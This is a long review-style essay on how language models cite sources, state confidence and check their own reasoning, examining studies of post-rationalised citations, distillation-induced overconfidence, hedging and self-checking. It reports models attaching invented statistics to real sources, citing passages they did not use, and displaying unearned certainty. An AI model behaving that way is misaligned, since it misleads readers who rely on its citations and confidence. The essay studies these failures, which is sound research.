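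The control left the main form of the test intact, but the new rates were much lower than the old ones. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in relevant, uncited passages and tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. On Natural Questions, 52 of 371 claims (14.0%) followed the planted words, compared with 57% for Command R+. The experiments differed in the model, the prompt and the choice of words, and the newer one counted every claim whether or not the phrase reappeared, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the model.

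### Does rewarding correct answers help?

The same experiment tested whether RLVR makes citations more faithful. Three teams had trained search agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by rewarding correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan gave these agents and the original Qwen model the same passages and prompt, and measured how often each model's citations followed the planted words.

| Questions | Starting model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
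|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was measurably better than the starting model. R-Search was worse on all four sets of questions, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. This makes sense, because none of the rewards depended on the citations.

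The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, which is half the starting model's post-rationalisation rate on Natural Questions. If an agent had cut that rate from 14% to 9%, the difference might well have gone undetected. For Search-R1 on those questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The evidence that RLVR doesn't cure post-rationalisation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has no modest benefit.

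Another reason for caution is that the agents had learned to run their own searches over several turns, but here they had to answer from five passages chosen for them. Search-R1 also responded "I don't know" to 42% of Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the starting model, so the two models' rates are based on somewhat different questions. Finally, the agents' training included material about searching as well as the reward, and Khan and Bhuyan had no version trained on that material without reinforcement learning. A version trained on that material by imitation would have been especially useful, because it would have shown whether copying cited answers changes how a model picks its sources.

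### What a moved citation proves

The citation moving to the cartoon doesn't show that the model never used the Ledger article. The second answer comes from a different prompt, which the model may process differently. It might take the fact from the article in the first run, then in the second cite the passage that repeats the model's own wording. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the planted words don't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require looking at its internal states.

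Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection themselves. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the cartoon summary does contain some of the answer's words, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following that instruction. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits. They also always put the planted words at the end of a passage, where a model might give them extra weight. And for 37% of the Natural Questions, all five passages came from a single document, so a citation that moved would still lead the reader to the right article.

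The 14% is therefore best read as a measure of how easily a few matching words can redirect a citation. The share of citations that were originally unfaithful could be lower, for the reasons above, or higher, because matching words don't always redirect a post-rationalised citation. A more direct test would change the fact in the cited article, for example by replacing Ledger's name with another actor's. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the altered article, the answer could not have come from that article. Wallat and colleagues list this as a condition for faithful citations, but their experiment didn't test it.

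Another approach is to look inside the model. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple factual questions, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching, which copies parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

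For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", an important signal came from the word "Uganda" in the question, which repeated a name in the passage. Swapping the model's internal state at that word between runs was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both. The state at the answer, "Kampala", wasn't among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may produce citations through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer, and that this process relies heavily on matching names.

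This makes post-rationalisation more plausible, but it doesn't settle the question about the Joker. Most of the experiment tested whether the model would cite a single passage, not which of five it would choose. The researchers also found a cluster of effects around the final words of the answer, so the two processes probably aren't fully separate. A matching name is a sensible first clue that a passage is relevant, and a person checking sources would use it too, but a passage can name Uganda without mentioning its capital.

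Word-matching is also the shortcut that the training loss allowed in the bridge example. Instruction-tuned models seem to use something like it, but these experiments don't compare a model before and after it learned to cite, so they can't show that the model learned the shortcut through imitation.

### Losing the source inside a research agent

The planting test suits a single model that reads five passages. In a deep research agent, the model that writes the report may never have seen the page it cites. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems in which some models search the web, others turn the results into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. Among sentences that need a citation, the share whose citations support them (citation recall) was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

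These systems log what each model received and wrote. Hirsch and colleagues started from a faulty sentence in the final report and checked whether the orchestrator's inputs supported it, whether those inputs had citations, and whether the orchestrator had kept the citations. If all three were true, they moved back to the model that had written the inputs and repeated the check until they found the error. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its inputs didn't support. In the rest, the inputs supported the statement, but either they had no citations or the orchestrator had dropped some or all of the citations.

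An unsupported citation is weak evidence that a model made the claim up. MS-Agent sometimes cited the reference numbers of its own internal notes instead of the web pages behind them, so the reader saw a citation that led nowhere even when the sentence had a proper source. TrajectoryKit had a more serious problem. It used the same small model throughout, and 95% of its errors were unsupported statements, often precise statistics it had invented and attached to real sources.

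Tracing of this kind can show that a citation is unfaithful, because a model can't have used text that never reached it. But when the automated judge finds a passage that would support a sentence, that doesn't prove the citation is faithful, because the model may have already known the fact. The judge also makes mistakes. In a test on 50 sentences, its diagnosis matched the one human annotators settled on in 76% of cases.

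In the logs, MS-Agent's search model, which summarised one page at a time, made errors in 0.9% of the sentences sampled. AI-Q's search model summarised several pages together and made errors in 62.0%. The two systems used different models, but the contrast fits Onweller and colleagues' idea that citations go wrong when models combine sources.

Hirsch and colleagues used this to test two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of another model's notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence, from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation had almost the same effect on recall and raised precision to 91.0%. The standard errors are about four points, so the gains in recall could be due to chance, and the evidence that the extracts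 improved precision is only somewhat stronger.

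## Do copied statements of confidence match how often the model is right?

Readers who can't check a source often judge an answer by how confident it sounds. A model can express confidence through a number, a hedging word such as "probably", or a stock caveat such as "I am not a doctor". Training a student model to match a better-informed teacher pushes its stated confidence close to 100%, but the models in the main experiment were already badly overconfident before this training. The most effective fixes replace the teacher's confidence with a measurement of the student's own.

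### Scoring stated confidence

The overconfidence gap (mean stated confidence minus accuracy) can hide errors that cancel out, so researchers add other measures. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, compares confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

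Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. Suppose a model gets seven out of ten questions right:

| Stated confidence | Gap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on all ten | +30 points | 0.30 | 0.30 |
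| 90% on five (three right), 50% on five (four right) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% on the seven right, 0% on the three wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, overconfidence on half the answers cancels out underconfidence on the other half. The model in the third row is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so researchers also measure how often a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one. The usual version, AUROC, gives half credit for ties, so 0.5 is chance level, while a stricter version gives ties no credit.

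### The teacher's certainty without the teacher's evidence

Zhang and colleagues studied a kind of on-policy distillation in which one model plays both roles. The student sees only the question $x$. The teacher is the same model with extra text $z$ in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The student writes an answer and then a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85", and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's by lowering

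$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, z)\big)\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero only when they match. The sum over tokens includes those in the confidence statement. A teacher that is given the solution assigns high probability to a confidence near 1.0, and training moves the student towards stating the same.

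The paper supports this account with three propositions. Let $R$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of being right, and let $\mu_T(x,z)$ be the teacher's.

Proposition 1 is that the student can't work out the teacher's chance of success from the question alone. If $z$ carries information about correctness that $x$ lacks, written $I(R;Z \mid X) > 0$, then the best estimate of $\mu_T$ from $x$ is $\mu(x)$, and some error always remains:

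$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_T(X,Z) - g(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)\big] > 0$$

Suppose half of all hints give the model a 90% chance of being right and the other half give it a 30% chance. A student that can't see the hint does best to state 60%, its own success rate, but this will always be 30 points away from the model's chance of being right with the hint.

Proposition 2 is that extra information makes the teacher's text more predictable. If $z$ is informative about the reasoning $A$, then

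$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_\theta(A \mid X,Z))\big] < H(A \mid X)$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Matching the teacher penalises the student for spreading its probabilities over several lines of reasoning, even if that spread reflects what it knows.

Proposition 3 concerns the choice of $z$, which developers select because it helps. If the teacher's average chance of success is at least $\mu(x)$ on every question and higher on some, then

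$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)\big] > 0$$

and the student's target is too optimistic on average. In the hint example, a developer who kept only the good hints would have a teacher that is right 90% of the time and a student that is right 60% of the time.

The proofs are sound, but they don't fully support the paper's explanation. Proposition 3 mostly restates its own assumption, averaged over all questions, and none of the propositions covers the confidence number the model states. A student model with more concentrated probabilities will plausibly state higher confidence too, but only an experiment can show that it does.

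### Did distillation make overconfidence worse?

Zhang and colleagues ran that experiment with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on science questions and on tasks that involve calling software tools. The teacher sees a demonstration in one distillation method, SDFT, and a successful earlier attempt in the other, SDPO. The table gives mean stated confidence and, in brackets, the overconfidence gap in points.

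| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% (+58.7) | 97.2% (+48.1) | 93.5% (+12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% (+32.4) | 99.6% (+32.0) | 97.3% (+31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1% (+49.3) | 88.2% (+43.0) | 94.9% (+31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% (+36.7) | 98.1% (+30.5) | 98.5% (+30.5) |

The paper concludes that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and widens the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, but in its own figures the gap narrowed in all eight comparisons. Stated confidence rose each time, but accuracy rose more. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B stated 99.6% confidence on tool use and got 67.6% of the tasks right. That 32.0-point gap is severe, but it was 32.4 points before training, when the model stated 97.1% confidence and got 64.7% right. SDFT also slightly improved the ECE and the Brier score for both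 models on both tasks.

Distillation added 7.5 points to Qwen3-8B's confidence on science questions, where it was already far too confident. If its confidence had stayed at the original 89.7%, its improved accuracy of 49.1% would have left a gap of 40.6 points instead of 48.1. Confidence can also become uninformative as it nears 100%. On tool use, Qwen3-8B gave right answers strictly higher confidence than wrong ones in 39.6% of pairs before SDFT and 8.5% afterwards. But this wasn't true of every model, since Olmo's figure on the same task rose from 35.1% to 50.3%.

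The experiment is only an analogy for imitation fine-tuning, because the student wrote its own text and the teacher was another copy of the same model. Training on a stronger model's answers could pass on unearned certainty in the same way. The authoritative tone of the 2023 ChatGPT imitations is some evidence for this, but Gudibande and colleagues didn't ask those models to state a confidence.

### Using the student's own success rate

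Zhang and colleagues' repair, called CaOPD, keeps the teacher's reasoning as a target but replaces its confidence. The new confidence label is an estimate of $\mu(x)$, the share of the student's $K$ attempts that a checker marks as right:

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k)$$

where $a_k$ is the $k$-th attempt. If the student gave the right year for the bridge in three out of eight attempts, the label would be 0.375. The method writes this number over the confidence in the student's answer and also over any confidence figure in the teacher's extra text. Training then continues as before.

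For Qwen3-8B on tool use, CaOPD cut the gap left by SDFT from 32.0 points to −0.7, and accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.6%. The share of pairs in which the right answer had higher confidence rose from 8.5% to 55.5%. But the ECE fell only from 0.321 to 0.228, so much of the improvement in the gap came from overconfidence and underconfidence cancelling out, as in the second row of the ten-question example. In other settings, Qwen3-8B became underconfident by 11.8 points on science questions, and Olmo trained with SDPO remained overconfident by 22.7 points.

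Some of the correction carried over to new material. After training on tool use and testing on chemistry, the ECE was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with plain SDFT. The paper calls the SDFT result a collapse, although the model's ECE on science questions had been 0.587 before any training.

A model's internal state may also contain information about its chance of being right that its stated confidence leaves out. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to predict whether five open models had answered correctly. The best probes had a lower ECE than the models' stated confidence, by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics. Part of this gap is expected, because the probes were trained on right-or-wrong labels and so could learn each model's overall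 accuracy. But the probes also improved AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15, and knowing a model's overall accuracy doesn't help rank one of its answers above another.

### Rewarding calibration

Reinforcement learning can target calibration directly. Ordinary RLVR rewards a lucky guess in full. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in a method called RLCR. The model states a confidence $q$ with each answer and earns

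$$\text{reward} = r - (q - r)^2$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as $2pq - q^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of success. With a 60% chance, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. The correctness term matters too. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, a model could score perfectly by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

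Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, six other benchmarks | ECE, six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
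| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the six other benchmarks, RLVR worsened calibration while accuracy barely changed. This shows more clearly than any of Zhang and colleagues' results that training can make a model's confidence less reliable, and here the model had no teacher to copy. RLCR was much better calibrated, although its ECE of 0.21 is still large.

The researchers also separated the effect of the reward from that of writing about uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model scored 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. Writing about uncertainty therefore had little effect unless training had tied the stated confidence to whether the answer was correct.

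One variant added imitation by training the model on 500 analyses that DeepSeek-R1 had written of the model's own solutions, before reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This gave the best calibration of any RLCR model, with an ECE of 0.18 on other tasks, compared with 0.25 without the analyses. But accuracy on those tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the analyses and 47.8% for the base model. Damani and colleagues suspect that the supervised training caused the model to lose some of its earlier knowledge.

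Researchers disagree about whether calibration rewards themselves reduce accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' main comparisons, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the tasks it was trained for. When Zhang and colleagues ran RLCR on Qwen3-8B, it reached 65.8% on science questions, against 74.5% for reinforcement learning that rewarded correctness alone. On tool use the figures were 61.9% and 65.7%, and Olmo lost 6 to 8 points. The derivation above shows that the best possible policy loses no accuracy, but not that training will find that policy. The teams used different models and tasks, and each was comparing its own method with rivals. The loss probably depends on the setup, and neither result shows how large it would be elsewhere.

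### Hedging words

Users rarely ask for a percentage, so most models express doubt in words, if at all. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict how much confidence people would hear in a sentence (*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*). By this measure, GPT-5-mini's ordinary answers had an ECE of 0.48 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. It answers about 20% of them correctly. Asking it to hedge when uncertain reduced its ECE to 0.34, but the same request reduced gpt-oss-120b's only from 0.66 to 0.63. Both models were trained with a mix of methods, so these scores don't show whether imitation had an effect.

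Supervised fine-tuning can teach better hedges if the examples describe the student's own uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 factual questions, measured what fraction of the other nine samples agreed with each answer, and converted that fraction into a phrase. For example, if six of the nine gave the same year for the bridge, the agreement would be 0.67 and the phrase would be "likely". A second model worked the phrase into the answer, and they trained the first model on the results.

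To evaluate the method, the researchers compared the confidence a model's wording conveyed with the consistency of its samples, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions. The method uses the same training loss as imitation fine-tuning, but the hedges come from a different source. The source of the labels also explains why "I don't know" labels worked when they matched a student's knowledge and failed when they were placed at random.

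The resulting sentences can be strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." On the main test set, 54% of its answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible". These phrases accurately reflect disagreement among the model's samples, but "I don't know" would be clearer to most readers.

A model can also be consistently wrong. If it gives 1930 in all ten samples, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning teaches it to call that date certain, even if the bridge opened in 1931. CaOPD would give the same answer a confidence of zero because it checks the attempts against an answer key. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning needs no key, so it works on far more questions, but as Eikema and colleagues acknowledge, it can't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

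Even a well-chosen hedge may mean different things to different readers. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 crowd ratings of hedged sentences and kept only the 12,762 that fell close to the averages of their most careful raters. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others probably reflected real disagreement. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a hedge as conveying a range of probabilities. Its method corrects a model's confidence using past results, finds hedges with a matching range, and has another model rewrite the answer. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on familiar types of question, though language models stood in for human readers.

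### Do stock caveats appear where the risk is?

"I am not a doctor" is true whatever answer a model gives, so it can't be miscalibrated the way a percentage can. It could still help users if models said it more often when an answer might hurt them. Studies of medical answers have counted such caveats in commercial and open models, which also had mixed training.

The best evidence that caveats respond to risk comes from Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave four models 227 real questions from patients and found that 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional or included a similar disclaimer. All four models gave more explicit advice as the questions became more urgent. But three of the four usually recommended a doctor even for low-urgency questions, which the raters considered suitable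 for self-care or delayed evaluation. A patient therefore learns little from being told to see a doctor unless the advice is to go immediately.

Urgency is also easier to detect than error, because the symptoms are in the prompt. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, described ten invented eye problems to each model five times and judged 50% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 38% of DeepSeek R1's to be potentially harmful. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers that disclaimed the ability to diagnose barely correlated with the share that were harmful, but with only ten cases, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

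Whether a model adds a disclaimer can depend more on the format of the question than on its content. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) studied questions about low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions, compared with 28% of answers that involved interpreting images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 included one in at least 84% of their text answers and in none of their image answers. Yet *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's readings of hip X-rays and 60.0% of Claude's. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* (2025) found that one style of prompt produced cautionary statements in around 70% of answers about Kawasaki disease, while another cut GPT-4o's rate to 1.3%. Readers therefore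 can't conclude that an answer without a caveat is safer.

### How people react to hedges

Even an accurate hedge is useful only if people act on it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 chooses and places one. The person can't see the model's board. The researchers showed 210 participants these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

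| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

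Participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones with only the original message. Well-placed hedges helped them about as much as seeing the board did. But the researchers used the correct answers to place those hedges, which no deployed model could do.

For the more realistic version, they asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. Of the 42 moves this flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, only slightly more than the roughly 64% expected from flagging moves at random. This was partly because the model's probabilities often showed too little uncertainty. In a separate test, adding similar-looking pieces to the board raised its error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed its stated uncertainty, because it tended to shift its confidence to one of the look-alikes.

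Participants had no way to tell the two kinds of hedging apart, and they rated the model's apparent confidence similarly with the well-placed hedges (58.5 out of 100) and the others (56.6). When a right move came with a hedge, participants accepted it 49% of the time, down from 87%. Their acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because hedges elsewhere made an unhedged message seem safer. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The evidence for that is tentative, since participants were not significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the description alone. They were also judging recordings, so they never found out which hedges were justified and could not learn to ignore the hedges.

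Describing the piece precisely reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points. Adding the perfectly placed hedges to that description reduced it by about the same amount again. The precise description required no estimate of uncertainty and left acceptance of right moves almost unchanged, because participants could compare it with the instruction and judge for themselves.

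## Do models that copy reasoning check their work or only sound as if they do?

Unlike a hedge, which warns the reader that an answer may be wrong, a check should catch the error before the reader sees it. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and these traces are full of phrases like "Wait" and "let me double-check". Developers now train smaller models to copy these traces. The smaller models solve many more problems afterwards, so they learn more than a manner of speaking. But their self-checking passages seldom turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the same is true of models trained by reinforcement learning.

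### Students solve more problems

R1's habits come from reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a forerunner called R1-Zero. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a simple output format, and showed it no worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, an American competition exam with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. The reward did not directly favor checking, so the habit presumably spread because attempts that included it succeeded more often.

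DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, using about 800,000 examples for the Qwen models. According to DeepSeek's model card, the 7-billion-parameter student solves 55.5% of the AIME 2024 problems and the 32-billion-parameter one solves 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 9.3% for GPT-4o. The larger of these students is also one of the two that produced less accurate references than Alibaba's versions. Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, a DOI is something a student can't work out if it has never learned it.

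In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems, including the roughly 15% that R1 got wrong. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.8% to 61.2%. Other teams had used reinforcement learning to train three models from the same base on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, and these scored between 27.3% and 50.6%. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what a model already writes. The base model hardly ever wrote "wait" or "alternatively", and reinforcement learning didn't make these words much more common, whereas the fine-tuned model used them about as often as R1.

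Copying a reasoning habit can help a model in a way that copying a citation marker can't. A model predicts each token from the preceding text, including its own output, so a student that has only learned to write "Alternatively" and start again still gets a second attempt at the problem. In one AIME problem, the task is to find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. Hu, Lu and colleagues' student found 5624, which meets the condition, then wrote "But wait", tried other digits and reached the correct answer, 5694.

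### What happens if the copied traces are damaged?

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which part of a reasoning trace a model learns from. They took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on intact and damaged versions. They also trained it on an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

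| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Intact | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Without "wait" and similar keywords | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| Steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5% |

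Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters, but they go too far in adding that the content of individual steps hardly does. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may be sound until its last few lines, and training on traces with random digits throughout left the student unable to do mathematics at all. The small differences between the milder kinds of damage may be partly chance, because AIME 2024 was one of the four tests and a single problem on it moves the average by 0.8 points.

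Structure, in their sense, also affects whether a check can work. If the steps are shuffled, a check can come before the calculation it refers to, leaving it nothing to check. The student trained on fully shuffled traces began over 92% of its responses with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. Another student, whose training traces had lost two-thirds of their steps, used such keywords 45 times as often as the starting model but scored 53.5%, about three points below that model's score. These students had learned only the wording of checking, much as the student in the bridge example learned to write "[3]". Removing the keywords from otherwise intact traces lowered the score by only 3.3 points. The keywords are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain.

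### Scripted and forbidden "waits"

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance: Distilled Language Models Reason via Stylistic Replication* (unrelated to Wu and Aji's study of raters), give style a larger role. They prompted GPT-4o, not a specialised reasoning model, to write traces with scripted turns such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check", and kept about 18,000 that reached the right answer. Students trained on these did nearly as well as students trained on R1's traces. Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 46.7% with the scripted traces and to 53.3% with R1's.

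GPT-4o, the teacher, scored only 16.7% on that exam with the same prompt. The student scored far higher, so its improvement can't have come entirely from the teacher's skill. The copied layout must have helped it use abilities it already had.

Lippmann and Yang also altered the scripted traces so that they led to wrong answers. Students trained on those traces still beat their starting models, but Qwen2.5-32B lost about half of the gain on MATH500, a broader mathematics test, and two-thirds on AIME. Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone improves reasoning, because the altered traces still contained correct reasoning up to the answer. They also didn't train any students on ordinary GPT-4o working without the scripted turns, so the experiment can't show how much the turns added. Li and colleagues' result suggests that the words themselves added little.

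Hu, Lu and colleagues prevented their trained student model from writing "wait", "maybe", "but" and similar tokens. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, but its MATH500 score fell only from 93.8% to 91.7%. In one trace, the model switched to Chinese and wrote that it might have missed some cases, so the habit it had copied was not tied to particular English words. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the difficulty of writing ordinary English without "but".

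GPT-4o also counted the passages in which the student seemed to reflect on its own reasoning. On AIME 2024, the ban reduced these from 7.6 per answer to 4.6. But GPT-4o judged only how the passages read, so it could have counted some in which the student didn't actually check anything.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. It reports patterns that correspond to self-reflection and to verifying a computation. It also reports that some patterns found only in distilled models can be used to steer a model towards longer or more incisive thinking. These findings suggest that a student learns more than strings of words, but they don't show that its checks work. An internal pattern could control how often a student writes a check without making it better at finding errors.

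Copying a reasoning style can even make a model perform worse. The LessWrong post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* argues that training on another model's output can force a student into a way of reasoning that it uses badly. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* found that small models could end up worse at mathematics after training on a stronger model's polished solutions than after training on their own.

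### Do students write more when a problem is harder?

A model that checks its work sensibly should spend more effort on hard problems than on easy ones. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by how long people took to solve each problem. They gave 14 models six kinds of problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgments about causes, and correlated the length of each model's reasoning with the human solving times.

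| Models | Average accuracy | Correlation with human time |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 97.2% | 0.64 |
| Its six students | 90.0% | 0.34 |
| Six instruction-tuned models of the same sizes | 85.7% | 0.53 |

The fourteenth model, DeepSeek-V3, had a correlation of 0.56. Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the students copied the length of R1's reasoning but did not learn where length is needed, and that distillation damaged an ability they had before.

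The claim about damage doesn't follow, because most of the "before" models are not the ones DeepSeek started from. DeepSeek's model card lists raw base models as the starting points for five of the six students. Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama student started from the instruction-tuned model that Hu, Peng and colleagues compared it with. The other comparison models are related models with different post-training, which may have made their answer lengths more human-like.

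The comparison with R1 doesn't have this problem, but it has others. R1 has 671 billion parameters and the students have between 1.5 and 70 billion, so different problems may be hard for them. Hu, Peng and colleagues also ran every model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, although DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. A repetitive trace is long for reasons unrelated to the problem's difficulty. The time people take on a problem is also an indirect measure of checking at best. Longer questions take people longer to read, and a student could check its work well without putting the most effort into the problems that take people longest.

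Hu, Peng and colleagues also report a "Linear Inflation Law", under which students inflate the length of their starting model's output by a factor of about 2.44 whatever the difficulty. They divided each model's average token count by its accuracy, and 2.44 is the slope of the line that relates the students' values to those of the comparison models, not a ratio of lengths. Since each value is an average over problems, the line shows that wordier models have wordier distilled counterparts, but it can't show how a student treats an easy problem compared with a hard one.

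A fixed multiplier would also contradict their main result. They correlated the logarithms of token count $C$ and human time $T$, and multiplying every token count by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm:

$$\text{Corr}(\log 2.44\,C,\ \log T) = \text{Corr}(\log C,\ \log T)$$

If the students had simply written 2.44 times as much on every problem, their correlation would have stayed at 0.53.

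Li and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite, and the "before" model in their experiment was actually the one they trained. The tests run from easiest to hardest.

| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 684 | 3,972 | 5.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 728 | 5,037 | 6.9 |
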